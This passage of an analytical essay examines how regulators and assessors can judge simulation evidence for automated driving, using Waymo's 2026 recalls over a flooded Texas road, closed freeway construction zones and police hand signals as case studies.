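GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes planned guidance that will explain the requirements with examples, including how to assess the credibility of simulation. The guidance is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for possible adoption in March 2027. A coming standard from ISO, the international standards body, covers how to assess a virtual test environment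 as a whole but excludes the validation of individual models such as sensor models. It will give assessors little help with an image generator, because the generator takes the place of the camera.

It also matters who checks the results. In comments on the draft to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, Consumer Reports (2026) noted that manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and that the agency mainly intervenes after launch. It warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise. Text published by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors test the evidence to some extent by asking for variations of the manufacturer's scenarios, if the toolchain can handle them. Generative models suit such requests because an assessor can use them to change the weather or move a vehicle on the spot. Assessors would still need matched real drives to know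 whether the new results reflect driving on the road.

### Waymo's flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo showed generated flood scenes when it announced its world model in February 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a Texas road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). The company then recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which, on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

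These facts show that a company able to generate flood scenes can still operate cars that drive into floodwater. They are weak evidence about the quality of Waymo's simulator, because several explanations fit them. Waymo may never have run this software in flood scenes, or may have tested it on quiet residential streets but not on faster roads. The software may have failed in simulation, and Waymo may have judged the risk acceptable. Or the software may have passed because the simulation was wrong, which is the only one of these explanations that would count against the generated scenes.

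The description of the defect suggests that more realistic water would not have helped much. The car detected the flooded lane and slowed down, so the fault was in what it did next. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it reacted to the water. To judge whether the car should stop, a tester has to decide how deep the water is. Water in a generated picture has no depth unless the simulator assigns one, and the physics engine needs that depth to calculate when the car loses control.

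Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. According to NHTSA's recall letter (2026), the company had tightened weather restrictions and updated maps for all the vehicles by 20 April, while a final remedy was still in development. This puts the reply to the coverage objection into practice, since a car that avoids flood-prone roads in heavy rain needs less evidence about how it handles floods.

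Road works caused a longer series of problems. In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles that could enter closed motorway construction zones at speed, Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that several cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's motorways, and the company issued another recall over closed lanes, according to Chen (2026) in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. A second recall that month concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless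 fleet.

Closed lanes are far more common than tornadoes, and developers can record them, reconstruct them or generate them from a layout. But each closure combines cones, signs, barriers and police cars differently, and a test set can contain hundreds of closures without the combination that misleads the system. The problem returned after five months, which suggests that the tests behind the first recall, whatever mix of simulation and driving they used, did not cover enough of these combinations.

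Each incident also provides a real failure in a rare situation with a complete log, which the generated scenes lacked. Waymo could load the recalled software, rebuild the flooded road or the closed ramp, and check whether the simulated car makes the same mistake. It could then generate the scene from its layout alone and run the software again. If neither version reproduced the incident, Waymo would have good reason to doubt the software's passes in similar scenes. Reproducing the incidents would prove less, because a simulator that reproduces only 37% of such failures would still reproduce three out of three about one time in 20.
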